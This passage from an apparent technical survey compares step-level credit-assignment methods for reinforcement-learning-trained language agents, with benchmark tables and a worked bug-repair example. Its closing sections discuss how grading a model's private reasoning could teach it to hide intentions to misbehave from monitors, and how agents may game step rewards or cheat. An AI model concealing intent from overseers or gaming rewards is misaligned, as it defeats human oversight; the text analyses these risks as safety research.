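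Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that require several documents, with eight attempts per question and up to 60 tool turns. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed document collection, and on three benchmarks that use the open web. GSPO in the table is a GRPO variant that limits updates per response instead of per token.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average of four, 4B | Average of four, 30B |
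|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 39.7 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

Outcome rewards alone account for most of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6 highlighted in the paper's summary. Turn credit added about six points over GRPO, and only 2.9 over GSPO for the larger model on BrowseComp-Plus. GiGPO did worse than GRPO here, perhaps because search agents rarely return to the same state.

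With the smaller model, rewarding the plain change in log-probability scored 32.4, and TRACE's formula scored 35.5. Looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9, below GRPO's. These comparisons come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### IGPO and information gain

*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO, Wang et al.) had already used the answer's likelihood. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes IGPO as rewarding each turn by how much it changes the per-token probability that the agent's current model assigns to the answer. The last turn gets the outcome reward. IGPO needs no second model, only one extra pass over the answer at each turn.

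In the composer example, IGPO would give the three calls rewards of +0.08, −0.05 and +0.75 if the current model gave the same probabilities as the frozen copy. The search's reward is about a ninth of the reward for opening the biography, compared with nearly a quarter under TRACE's one-step reward. IGPO's rewards can also change during training even if the agent's searches stay the same. For example, if the model memorises the answer, the answer's probability is high from the start of the transcript, so a good search gets almost no reward.

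*CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by using a frozen model, and rewards the plain change in log-probability. Tao and colleagues didn't test IGPO itself, so their result of 32.4 for that kind of reward is the closest thing to a comparison.

Wang et al. report better accuracy and data efficiency than strong baselines. Like TRACE, their method still provides a signal when every attempt fails. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards search queries for information gain and gets 43.0 per cent of answers exactly right across seven question-answering benchmarks, only 0.9 points more than GiGPO. It takes about 6.4 per cent more training time than a method with outcome rewards only. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses information gain to choose which partial attempts to expand.

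### When the answer is long, or likely for the wrong reason

All of these methods need a reference answer, preferably a short one. Tao and colleagues tested their method only on questions with short, known answers. For the bug repair, the reference answer would be a patch. An agent working towards a different but equally good fix might lower that patch's probability. Opening the right file would raise it, partly because the patch repeats lines from that file, even if the agent has not understood the bug.

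An answer can also become more likely without good evidence. For example, a page that lists ten towns raises the probability of each. If the agent's reasoning stays in the scored text, the agent could earn credit by listing candidates itself.

*Dr. Free* (2026) deals with a similar problem in generating practice questions for search agents. It takes the answer's likelihood given the full evidence and subtracts the answer's highest likelihood given any of several shortcuts, such as incomplete evidence. A question earns credit only if the difference is positive. The same comparison could filter step rewards, but someone would have to decide which shortcuts to test.

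*InfoPO* (2026) scores each turn without using an answer. It hides the feedback from that turn and measures how much the agent's next action depends on it. A misleading result can change the next action as much as a useful one, so InfoPO combines this measure with the outcome reward.

### Implicit process reward models

Comparing two models also removes the need for a reference answer. Suppose training maximises the average reward R minus β times the drift from a reference model. For a single response y, the best possible model is:

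π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each task that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relation to train on preference pairs. Write ρ(y) for β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the model in training. The loss is the usual one for reward models, with ρ as the score:

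L = −log σ(ρ(preferred) − ρ(rejected))

Z is the same for both responses and cancels. After training, ρ acts as a reward for a whole response. Since a transcript's probability is a product, ρ is a sum over its turns:

ρ(transcript) = Σₜ β log(π(aₜ | history) / π_ref(aₜ | history))

The probabilities of the tool results don't depend on either model, so they cancel. Each remaining term is a step score, which is positive if the trained model gives the agent's response a higher probability than the reference model does. This kind of scorer is called an implicit process reward model.

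*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that the scorer can learn from separate attempts with outcome labels, without needing pairs, and that this training also produces step scores. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd didn't improve results in mathematics any further, though those labels are noisy. *AgentRM* applied the idea to agents, using 16 attempts per task and training the total score to match the environment's measure of progress.

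The sum up to turn t is also a kind of value:

Σ up to t = β log E_ref[exp(ρ(transcript)/β) | transcript up to t]

The average is over the reference model's possible continuations. Suppose the scorer's totals match the outcomes up to a constant, and each action fully determines its tool result. With β = 1 and the success probabilities from the bug repair, the value before turn 2 is log(1 + 0.40 × 1.718) = 0.52, up to the same constant, and the value after it is 0.42. Turn 2 then scores −0.11, which means the scorer gives the wrong path a probability about 10 per cent lower than the reference model does. Turns 3, 4 and 5 score +0.25, +0.27 and +0.07, so an ideal scorer divides the credit sensibly.

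Real scorers are less reliable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that training constrains only the total for a complete response, and many ways of dividing that total among the steps satisfy the constraint. Least-squares decomposition has the same problem, but using probabilities rules out one bad division. At each turn, π/π_ref averages 1 over the reference model's possible responses, so the scorer can't reward every report that might follow a passing test. It can still raise the probability of the exact wording in successful transcripts.

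Gao and colleagues tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. On ProcessBench, the scorer trained with DPO reached an F1 score of 27.8, and the one trained with outcome labels reached 25.4. Training the score at every token to predict the outcome raised F1 to 39.1. When the scorers had to choose among complete answers, their accuracies were much closer, at 25.1, 26.3 and 28.1 per cent respectively. One scorer can therefore be nearly as good as another at ranking whole attempts but much worse at finding the wrong step.

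*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that very unlikely tokens are another source of error. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in ten thousand, the log-ratio is 4.6, although neither model would normally write that token. The paper corrects for this by weighting each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models.

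### iStar

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an implicit scorer alongside the agent. Their method, iStar, first appeared as OPRL. After each batch of attempts, iStar pairs successful and failed attempts at the same task and trains the scorer on these pairs with the DPO loss. The reference model is the version of the agent that produced the batch, so it changes as the agent improves.

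A turn's reward is the log-ratio for the whole response. iStar subtracts the group's average step reward, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the usual advantage:

A(turn) = A(attempt) + α × A(step)

Turn 2 of the bug repair gets negative credit in the successful attempt only if its weighted step advantage is negative and larger in magnitude than the attempt's positive advantage.

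The results below are success rates averaged over three training runs with 7-billion-parameter models. RLOO is similar to GRPO but leaves each attempt out of its own baseline. PRIME uses an implicit scorer to reward each token.

| Method | WebShop | Visual Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| iStar with RLOO | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

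iStar's gain is clearer on Sokoban than on WebShop, where its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the spread between runs. iStar also scored better than a version that used Sokoban's own step rewards, which Liu and colleagues call the ground truth. But those rewards are simple step penalties, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether iStar assigns credit correctly.

In a single-run test on WebShop, outcome rewards alone reached 76.6 per cent, token-level credit 82.0 and turn-level credit 89.1. This supports scoring whole turns, as Turn-PPO does, although the 89.1 came from a lucky run and the three-run average was 86.5.

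iStar also works without a test that gives a clear pass or fail. In SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals in conversation, Liu and colleagues treated attempts with a goal score above 6 out of 10 as successes. They report improvements of 14 and 48 per cent on hard scenarios, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. The actual improvements are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2 and 7 per cent.

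### Progress Advantage

iStar needs a scorer because the agent is still learning. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, instead take an agent that has already been through reinforcement learning and compare it with the model it started from. They use the log-ratio to score finished transcripts, not to train the agent.

Random tool results complicate the usual derivation. The reward for a step is then:

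r(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V*(s) − E[V*(next s)]

If each action determines what happens next, the value terms cancel over the transcript. With random results they don't, because the value the agent actually reaches differs from the expected one. So the log-ratio no longer gives the reward. It does still give the advantage, since the best action probabilities in any situation satisfy:

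π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

At turn 5 of the bug repair, the log-ratio would therefore score only the decision to run the tests, not their passing result.

The formula assumes that the trained model is the exact optimum for a known reference model. Many training methods limit the size of each update instead of penalising drift, and Oh and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect. Their proof shows that a model within such limits stays close to the reference, but that doesn't make it the optimum. The advantage is also defined slightly differently from usual, and the trained agent's own actions score above zero on average, so a plain sum favours long transcripts. Averaging the scores corrects for this.

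Oh and colleagues had the agent make eight attempts at each task and picked the one with the best score. The table compares this with a single attempt that always takes the most likely token, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Gemma4 4B, single attempt | Gemma4 4B, chosen from eight | Qwen3.5 9B, single attempt | Qwen3.5 9B, chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4, multi-turn tool calls | 19.0 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
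| WebShop | 32.0 | 45.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| AgentDojo, general tool tasks | 48.5 | 43.3 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| τ²-bench, airline service | 34.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

The method had the best average among the scorers tested, but it helped on only two of the four benchmarks, and on AgentDojo it did worse than a single attempt. Oh and colleagues also chose separately for each task how to combine token scores, though they report that one fixed choice still beats the baselines.

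Success prediction was measured by how often a successful attempt scored above a failed one, where chance is 0.5. On the 50 airline tasks, the log-ratio reached 0.72 to 0.87 and did better than a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge for three of the four agents. On the 114 retail tasks, it reached only 0.66 to 0.72, and the judge did better for three of the four agents, by 0.15 to 0.22.

The reference model may be part of the problem. Companies seldom release the model from just before reinforcement learning, so Oh and colleagues had to use earlier public versions. To test the effect, they trained their own agent on Sokoban and chose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. They picked a successful attempt every time when the reference was the model from just before reinforcement learning, but did only 4.1 points better than random choice with the earlier base model. Blending the base and final models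 recovered about 60 per cent of the difference.

On Frozen Lake, where moves sometimes slip, even the true reference did far worse than perfect selection. The theory predicts part of this gap, because a score that ignores luck doesn't separate a lucky attempt from an equally good unlucky one, though ignoring luck would be an advantage in training.

### Self-Credit

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes its signal from the turns that the agent itself cites as important. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary to replace it and lists the turns that supplied critical evidence. Despite its name, the method doesn't use probabilities as step scores.

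An agent could simply cite everything, so Self-Credit checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It matches similar turns, such as searches that return mostly the same documents, and multiplies their advantages by a weight:

- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra weight.
- The weight is larger if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn.
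- The extra weight disappears if a failed attempt also cites a matching turn.
- In a failed attempt, the penalty can increase if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn.

No weight is negative, so each turn keeps the sign of its attempt's advantage. Turn 2 of the successful bug repair would get at least +0.60 even if the agent never cited it and every failed attempt took the same wrong path.

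On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 47.0 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.4 for the best rival method. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 40.6 per cent, compared with 32.1 for the best rival. Each figure averages three training runs, but the test set has only 83 questions, so the leads amount to about five and seven questions. The scores aren't comparable with TRACE's because Yin and colleagues trained on other questions from the same benchmark.

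With citations but no comparison between attempts, the smaller model scored 28.9 per cent, below the 32.1 per cent of a method that writes summaries but gives every turn equal credit. Random citations with the comparison reached 32.5 per cent. Removing the extra penalty for repeated failures reduced the larger model's score from 47.0 to 34.9 per cent and made the smaller model search excessively without settling on an answer.

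### What each method needs

| Method | Reference answer | Model besides the agent | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Yes, preferably short | Frozen copy of the starting model | Not needed for turn credit |
| IGPO | Yes, preferably short | None | Not needed for turn credit |
| Implicit process reward model | No | Trained scorer and its reference | Needed to train the scorer, but not in pairs with outcome labels |
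| iStar | No | Scorer trained with the agent, and the agent's previous version | Paired attempts at the same task |
| Progress Advantage | No | The model from before reinforcement learning | Not needed for scoring |
| Self-Credit | No | None | Several attempts at the same task, ideally with both results |

TRACE is the most attractive of these methods for search agents whose questions have short known answers, because it can reward useful turns even when every attempt fails. iStar suits coding agents better, since coding tasks usually have tests but no single correct answer. However, iStar's scorer can't learn from a task on which every attempt fails, and Liu and colleagues tested iStar on shopping, puzzles and conversation, not on software repair.

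## Having people, rubrics or language models score each step

A reader can often identify which turns in a transcript mattered without rerunning the agent. The first graders were people, who judged the steps of mathematical solutions. Language models now do most of the grading, and their scores depend heavily on how much of the attempt they are given.

### Human step labels

Researchers trained the first process reward models on labels from people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* used such labels in 2022, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* used far more a year later, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Its annotators stopped at the first wrong step, which makes sense in mathematics because later steps usually depend on the error. An agent can recover from an error, though, and under this rule annotators would stop grading the bug repair at turn 2, before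 the agent found the right file.

Transcript length is the bigger obstacle. A transcript of 131,000 tokens is roughly 100,000 words, which takes six or seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading a group of eight attempts of that length would take more than 50 hours, and the labels would go out of date as the agent improved.

People also disagree about what a step was worth. In *TRIAGE* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled 135 steps from 18 transcripts and agreed on 88.1 per cent of them. The transcripts came from household, shopping and search tasks, which are much easier to follow than software repair. Human labels are still useful for checking a judge on a small sample.

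### Grading a 64-turn transcript with a judge

With turns as the unit, the first choice is how much text the judge reads before it scores one. For a transcript of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the options differ widely in cost:

| What the judge reads | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript once, scoring every turn | 1 | 131,000 |
| Each turn with five turns on either side | 64 | 1.4 million |
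| Each turn with everything before it | 64 | 4.3 million |
| Each turn with the whole transcript | 64 | 8.4 million |

Reusing the computation for text that several calls share narrows these gaps. The single call uses the least computation, but the judge has to score 64 decisions in one long text and may not assess all of them carefully.

A short window keeps the judge's attention on one decision but hides connections between distant turns. If the agent misreads the issue at turn 3 and the error surfaces at turn 50, no short window contains both turns. The judge also can't tell when the agent is reopening a file it read 20 turns earlier. Adding a short list of the files opened, edits made and tests run to each window would restore some of this information, though an error in the list would affect many scores.

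If the judge can only choose "good" or "bad", the fix at turn 4 and the report at turn 6 would probably get the same score. A scale from 0 to 10 can separate them, but only if the judge uses it consistently across tasks. Named categories are a compromise between the two, and they let a person check why a turn received its score.

Repeated grading reduces random errors. If a judge labels a turn correctly 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three calls would be right 90 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 94 per cent. In practice, calls to the same model with the same prompt share many errors, so the gain is smaller. Using different models or differently worded prompts should help more. Repetition won't remove a bias that affects every call, such as bias from knowing how the attempt ended.

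### Hindsight bias

Suppose again that bugs of this kind are in the first file seven times out of ten. Opening that file at turn 2 was then reasonable, even though the bug was elsewhere. A judge that knows how the run ended may blame this turn if the run failed, but call it sensible exploration if the run succeeded.

If the judge approves of every turn in a successful attempt and disapproves of every turn in a failed one, its scores only repeat the outcome reward. The scores do more damage if the judge penalises turns in failed attempts more than it rewards turns in successful ones. Suppose it gives a harmless exploratory turn −0.5 after a failure and 0 after a success. When 60 per cent of attempts fail, the turn averages −0.30, so training discourages it.

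Withholding the final grade doesn't fully solve this, because the transcript may still reveal the outcome. Xu and colleagues don't give their judge the outcome, but they let it read up to five turns on either side of the one it is grading. In the six-turn bug repair, that window always covers the whole transcript, including the passing tests, but in a 64-turn transcript most windows end well before the result.

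If all later turns are hidden, however, the judge can't tell whether a search led anywhere. One could call the judge twice, first with only the information the agent had when it acted, to assess whether the action was reasonable, and then with the later turns included, to assess what the action contributed. A large difference between the two assessments would suggest good or bad luck. None of the methods below combines them in this way.

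### Critics with the reference answer

According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a critic can use extra information in a baseline without biasing the policy gradient if that information is independent of the agent's next action, given the history. A correct answer written before the attempt, such as a reference patch, meets this condition. The attempt's outcome and later tool results don't, because they can depend on that action.

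In the extreme case, a critic with access to the outcome could predict it perfectly, so V would equal R. The advantage R − V would then be zero at every turn, and the agent would learn nothing.

A critic that has the reference patch will still give turn 2 a low score in this repository. Suppose opening the right file leads to success 55 per cent of the time and opening the wrong one 30 per cent. Opening the first file rather than the second then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points in seven repositories out of ten and lowers it by 25 in the other three, for an average gain of 10 points. Training on many repositories therefore still favours the first file, provided the scores reflect the sizes of these differences. A judge that gives wrong files very low scores but right ones only slightly high scores could reverse the average.

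Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several reasoning tasks, including Sudoku, where it filled one cell per turn. A critic that also received the solved grid led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic or a group average. The gain was largest on Sudoku, perhaps because an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a single move. The extra information only makes the credit less noisy, so a wrong move in a successful attempt can still get positive credit.

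*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference answer to score individual turns. The agent writes a Python function from a vague description and has up to ten rounds to ask for details. A language model plays the human collaborator and answers from the reference code. The attempt succeeds only if the function passes ten hidden tests.

The critic scores a response of L tokens by its average log-ratio, where c is the reference code:

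A(turn) = (1/L) Σ log[π_critic(token | history, c) / π_ref(token | history, c)]

This score resembles that of an implicit process reward model, but both models read the reference code, and the score is an average over tokens instead of a sum. The critic learns from pairs of better and worse transcripts of the same task. The agent then writes 16 candidate responses for each turn, and DPO trains it to prefer a response from the critic's top half to one from the bottom half. The agent never receives the reference code.

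| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Success rate on 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful transcripts | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole transcripts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL without averaging over tokens | 3.6% |

Scoring each turn did worse than DPO on whole transcripts when the critic couldn't see the reference code, so finer credit helped only when the critic had enough information. Removing the averaging made the agent's responses shorter and shorter until performance collapsed.

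Zhou and colleagues also gave the reference code to an untrained judge and used it to choose among candidate responses. This helped only a little, because length and formatting easily swayed the judge's choices away from responses that would help solve the task. The judge was another 8-billion-parameter model, so this is weak evidence against using stronger models as judges.

### A judge that reads the whole attempt

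Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, embrace hindsight. A frozen judge reads a search agent's complete transcript together with the correct answer, then marks each action as good or bad. Good actions share a total credit of 1:

turn credit = (1 if good, otherwise 0) / number of good actions

The final advantage is a weighted average of this credit and GRPO's advantage for the attempt.

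If the judge marked turn 2 of the bug repair, the wrong path, as bad and the other five turns as good, each good turn would get 0.20 and turn 2 would get 0. Averaging these scores with a GRPO advantage of +1.22 would give the good turns +0.71 and turn 2 +0.61. Training would still encourage the wrong path, only slightly less than the fix.

Sharing a fixed total also means that each useful search earns less credit when an attempt contains more of them. A single useful search earns 1, whereas four earn 0.25 each, even if the answer depended on all four.

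The method nevertheless improved results on four question-answering benchmarks, using a judge no larger than the agent. With 3-billion-parameter models, the average share of exactly correct answers was 34.3 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent for the best competing method. With 7-billion-parameter models, it was 38.4 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent. Training with outcome rewards alone collapsed after about 400 steps, while training with turn credit remained stable.

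Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that hindsight makes grading easier and more reliable. This is plausible for finding redundant searches once the answer is known. But their agents made at most four searches within 4,000 tokens, so the judge could read everything at once, which is much easier than judging a transcript of 131,000 tokens.

*ABSeeker* (2026) takes a related approach to longer searches, working back from a verified answer to credit every step, not only a few critical ones.

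### Which actions did success require?

Hindsight can also enter as a probability instead of a verdict. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ask how much more likely an action becomes once one knows that the attempt succeeded. Their method, HCAPO, builds on this ratio:

ρ = P(action | situation, success) / P(action | situation)

By Bayes' rule, ρ equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it, or Q/V. Taking the value after each turn of the bug repair as its action value gives:

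| Turn | ρ |
|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | 1.00 |
| 2. Wrong path | 0.75 |
| 3. Opens the right file | 1.83 |
| 4. Writes the fix | 1.64 |
| 5. Runs the tests | 1.11 |
| 6. Reports | 1.00 |

An exact ratio would therefore identify the wrong path. HCAPO approximates the ratio by adding the successful result to the model's prompt and measuring the average per-token probability of each action the agent took. It then divides each action's value by the average value over all actions in the attempt.

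That average is a poor substitute for the action's own probability without hindsight. Suppose the tokens of a test command have a probability of 0.9, those of the fix have 0.5, and the average across the attempt is 0.7. Dividing by the average gives ratios of 1.29 and 0.71, so the routine command would get more credit than the fix only because its wording is predictable. Tan and colleagues call the ordinary probability intractable, but the PPO-style update they use already computes it for every sampled response.

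HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the discounted outcome, normalises the result and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In a failed attempt the outcome is zero, so the ratio can't separate good turns from bad ones. In a successful attempt, HCAPO replaces negative hindsight credit with zero. This protects useful actions from a bad estimate, but it also lets turn 2 keep GRPO's full positive credit.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised success from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent on WebShop. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised ALFWorld success to 96.9 per cent. GiGPO, which matches repeated states, did about as well in its original study as the basic version of HCAPO, so the basic version offers no clear advantage over GiGPO.

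### Milestones

Many tasks have checkable stages, such as picking up an object and then heating it. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these stages to give credit for part of a failed attempt. Its method, BEACON, detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as an object's new state or a move to the next shopping page, so it needs neither a learned judge nor human labels.

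BEACON cuts the transcript at each milestone and rewards the steps leading up to it:

reward = milestone reward × γ^(steps remaining until the milestone)

Steps after the last completed milestone get zero reward. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. Failing at a later stage therefore doesn't reduce the stage-level credit for reaching an earlier milestone.

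Suppose opening the right file is a milestone in the bug repair, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. In the first attempt, the agent reads the issue, tries a wrong path and then opens the right file, so these turns get 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. A second attempt opens the right file at turn 2, so its first two turns get 0.90 and 1.00. Averaging the two attempts' mean rewards per step gives 0.93. Relative to this average, the wrong path gets −0.03 and opening the right file gets +0.07. But reading the issue in the first attempt gets −0.12, a larger penalty than the wrong path. BEACON favours quicker routes to a milestone, but it can penalise the wrong step for a delay.

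On ALFWorld tasks whose shortest solution takes more than seven steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 92.9 per cent with BEACON and 53.5 per cent with GRPO. During GRPO training, 39 to 47 per cent of attempts completed at least one milestone but failed the task.

Yan and colleagues also report that, at the peak, over 40 per cent of repeated actions received advantages of opposite sign in different attempts. They treat this as corrupted credit, but some of it is ordinary noise that GRPO averages out over many attempts. Milestones help by reducing the number of attempts needed to do so.

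BEACON assumes that what happens after a milestone depends little on how the agent reached it. This is reasonable when the milestone is holding the right object, but less so when it is opening the right file, because the agent's chance of writing the fix also depends on what it learned from the issue.

### Rubrics for each step

A rubric can cover useful steps that don't complete a stage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, have a language model write a rubric for each type of task before training begins. It contains three kinds of item:

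- Evidence items reward an action that reveals relevant information.
- Execution items reward an action that meets a requirement of the task.
- Invalidity items penalise commands that the environment can't parse or execute.

During training, TRCA checks these items against the observable result of each action, without calling a judge model. The approach is meant for early training, when few attempts succeed. In a sample from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5 per cent of attempts failed, and 85.6 per cent of groups of attempts contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found useful signals in 72.2 per cent of the actions in failed attempts.

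TRCA combines two rewards. The first, r_F, adds up the items that a step satisfies, including penalties. The second, r_B, counts only positive items that no earlier step satisfied:

reward = (1 − λ) × r_F + λ × r_B

Suppose the rubric for the bug repair has two evidence items (finding the faulty function and reading the failing test) and two execution items (editing the function and passing the tests), each worth 0.5. Turns 3, 4 and 5 would each satisfy a new item and earn 0.5. Turn 2 would earn nothing, because opening the wrong file is a valid command but satisfies no item. If the agent later viewed the faulty function again, r_F would give another 0.5 and r_B would give nothing. The agent can therefore still earn some reward by repeating itself unless λ is 1.

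With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA scored 6.0 to 12.6 per cent higher than the baselines on WebShop. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its average score on seven search benchmarks was 1.9 to 18.3 per cent higher. The method should work best where the environment clearly describes each action's effect. A coding rubric written in advance can easily include a check that tests pass, but its writer would struggle to anticipate every useful clue in an unfamiliar repository.

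### Separating exploration from lack of progress

Opening a file to rule it out changes nothing in the repository, and neither does opening the same file twice. The first can still be useful. TRIAGE asks a judge to distinguish such cases by giving each step one of four roles:

| Role | Example in software repair | Credit, c |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Makes the edit that fixes the bug | +1 |
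| Useful exploration | Reads a failing test for the first time | +0.5 |
| No progress | Runs a harmless but irrelevant command | −0.1 |
| Regression | Makes a wrong edit or repeats a known check | −0.5 |

The role adjusts GRPO's advantage for the attempt:

A(step) = A(attempt) + λc

The adjustment is small when λ is 0.2, the value used on ALFWorld and WebShop. In the bug repair, the advantage of turn 2 would fall from +1.22 to +1.12 if the judge labelled the turn a regression, or rise to +1.32 if the judge labelled it useful exploration. TRIAGE then normalises the advantages within the batch, which rescales this 0.20 difference. The roles have the most influence when the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, because A(attempt) is then zero.

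Xu and colleagues trained and tested each version ten times on ALFWorld and WebShop, more than most agent studies. They ran the search task only once. The results below are success rates in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 70.1 | 43.3 |
| GiGPO | 87.8 | 74.3 | – |
| One progress score from the judge | 84.8 | 72.1 | 45.9 |
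| TRIAGE | 87.5 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| TRIAGE without the exploration bonus | 85.8 | 75.5 | 47.5 |
| TRIAGE without the regression penalty | 81.4 | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| TRIAGE with a judge that doesn't reason first | 76.8 | 65.4 | 45.0 |

Roles worked better than a single progress score from the same judge with the same window. But the exploration bonus, the most distinctive part of the method, added at most 1.7 points. The regression penalty mattered more, especially on ALFWorld and WebShop, where nearly half of the audited steps were regressions.

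The last row shows that a poor judge can make training worse. Without reasoning first, the judge missed most of the regressions in successful attempts, and training on its labels did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks. Xu and colleagues also caution that a step's role doesn't establish that the step caused the outcome. Showing that a step was necessary would require changing it and rerunning the task.

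### Errors that the transcript doesn't reveal

Data analysis is hard for step judges to score because code can run without an error and still give the wrong result. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to draw a map with a 5.5-kilometre buffer around proposed roads. The program reported that it had saved the image, and a general process reward model accepted the step even though the buffer was missing.

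The opposite mistake is to penalise useful exploration. An agent may guess a column name, get an error and then inspect the file to find the right one. General process reward models penalised such steps heavily, even in attempts that reached the correct answer. On part of DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, using any of three such models to choose among candidate answers worked no better than taking the most common answer.

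Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, DataPRM, on more than 7,000 labelled examples. The model can run code to inspect files and intermediate results before it scores a step. It also gives a third, neutral score to errors that the agent can learn from and correct, so a wrong column name isn't scored as a fatal mistake.

Using DataPRM to choose among several attempts improved results by 7.21 per cent on ScienceAgentBench and by 11.28 per cent on DABStep. Agents trained with its step scores reached 78.73 per cent on DABench and 64.84 per cent on TableBench, both higher than with outcome rewards alone. An equivalent judge for software agents would open the changed file and run a small test instead of relying on the agent's description. The judge would need its own copy of the environment so that its checks didn't alter the agent's work.

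PROVER, from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the judge only to select a stretch of the transcript that may have been decisive. Fresh continuations from the environment then determine that stretch's credit. At eight reruns per point, checking one turn in a 64-turn transcript takes 16 partial reruns, compared with about 500 to check every turn. A bad choice by the judge wastes reruns but doesn't directly assign wrong credit. However, a decisive turn gets no extra credit if the judge overlooks it.

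### Private reasoning and the grader

Many models write private reasoning before they act, and a judge could grade a step more fairly if it could read why the agent took it.

The argument against showing graders a model's private reasoning concerns safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may reveal things that training discourages the model from showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders penalise that reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down without giving up the behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat.

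Keeping a model's private reasoning from graders is difficult in practice. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some graders at OpenAI accidentally had access to it. This affected 1.5 per cent of the transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect such exposure. A similar mistake at Anthropic affected 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

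OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of how easily people can monitor the model stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the added concern about deploying the models, though it could not rule out a rare but important effect. For instance, a model that mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand affected transcripts might have learned to stop doing so without visibly changing the average scores.

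Step-level grading makes this issue more pressing because a judge scores every turn instead of only the final result. CriticSearch shows its judge the agent's full reasoning, which may improve the labels but also trains the agent on how that reasoning looks. It would be safer to show the judge only tool calls, tool results and messages to the user. The agent could add a short public explanation to each action so that the judge can still assess why the agent took it, although the agent might learn to write explanations that score well.

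Even when the judge can't see the model's private reasoning, training usually applies a turn's credit to all the tokens the model wrote in that turn, including that reasoning. Redwood Research notes that rewards for outputs can also change the reasoning behind them. Hiding the reasoning therefore removes the direct pressure on its content but leaves some indirect pressure.

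## Training on per-step rewards without losing the real goal

Once every step has a score, training has to combine the scores with the outcome reward. Some ways of combining them let the agent raise its total reward without getting better at the task. Separately, if the agent earned the outcome reward by cheating, dividing that reward among the steps teaches it to cheat.

### Rewards, advantages and weights

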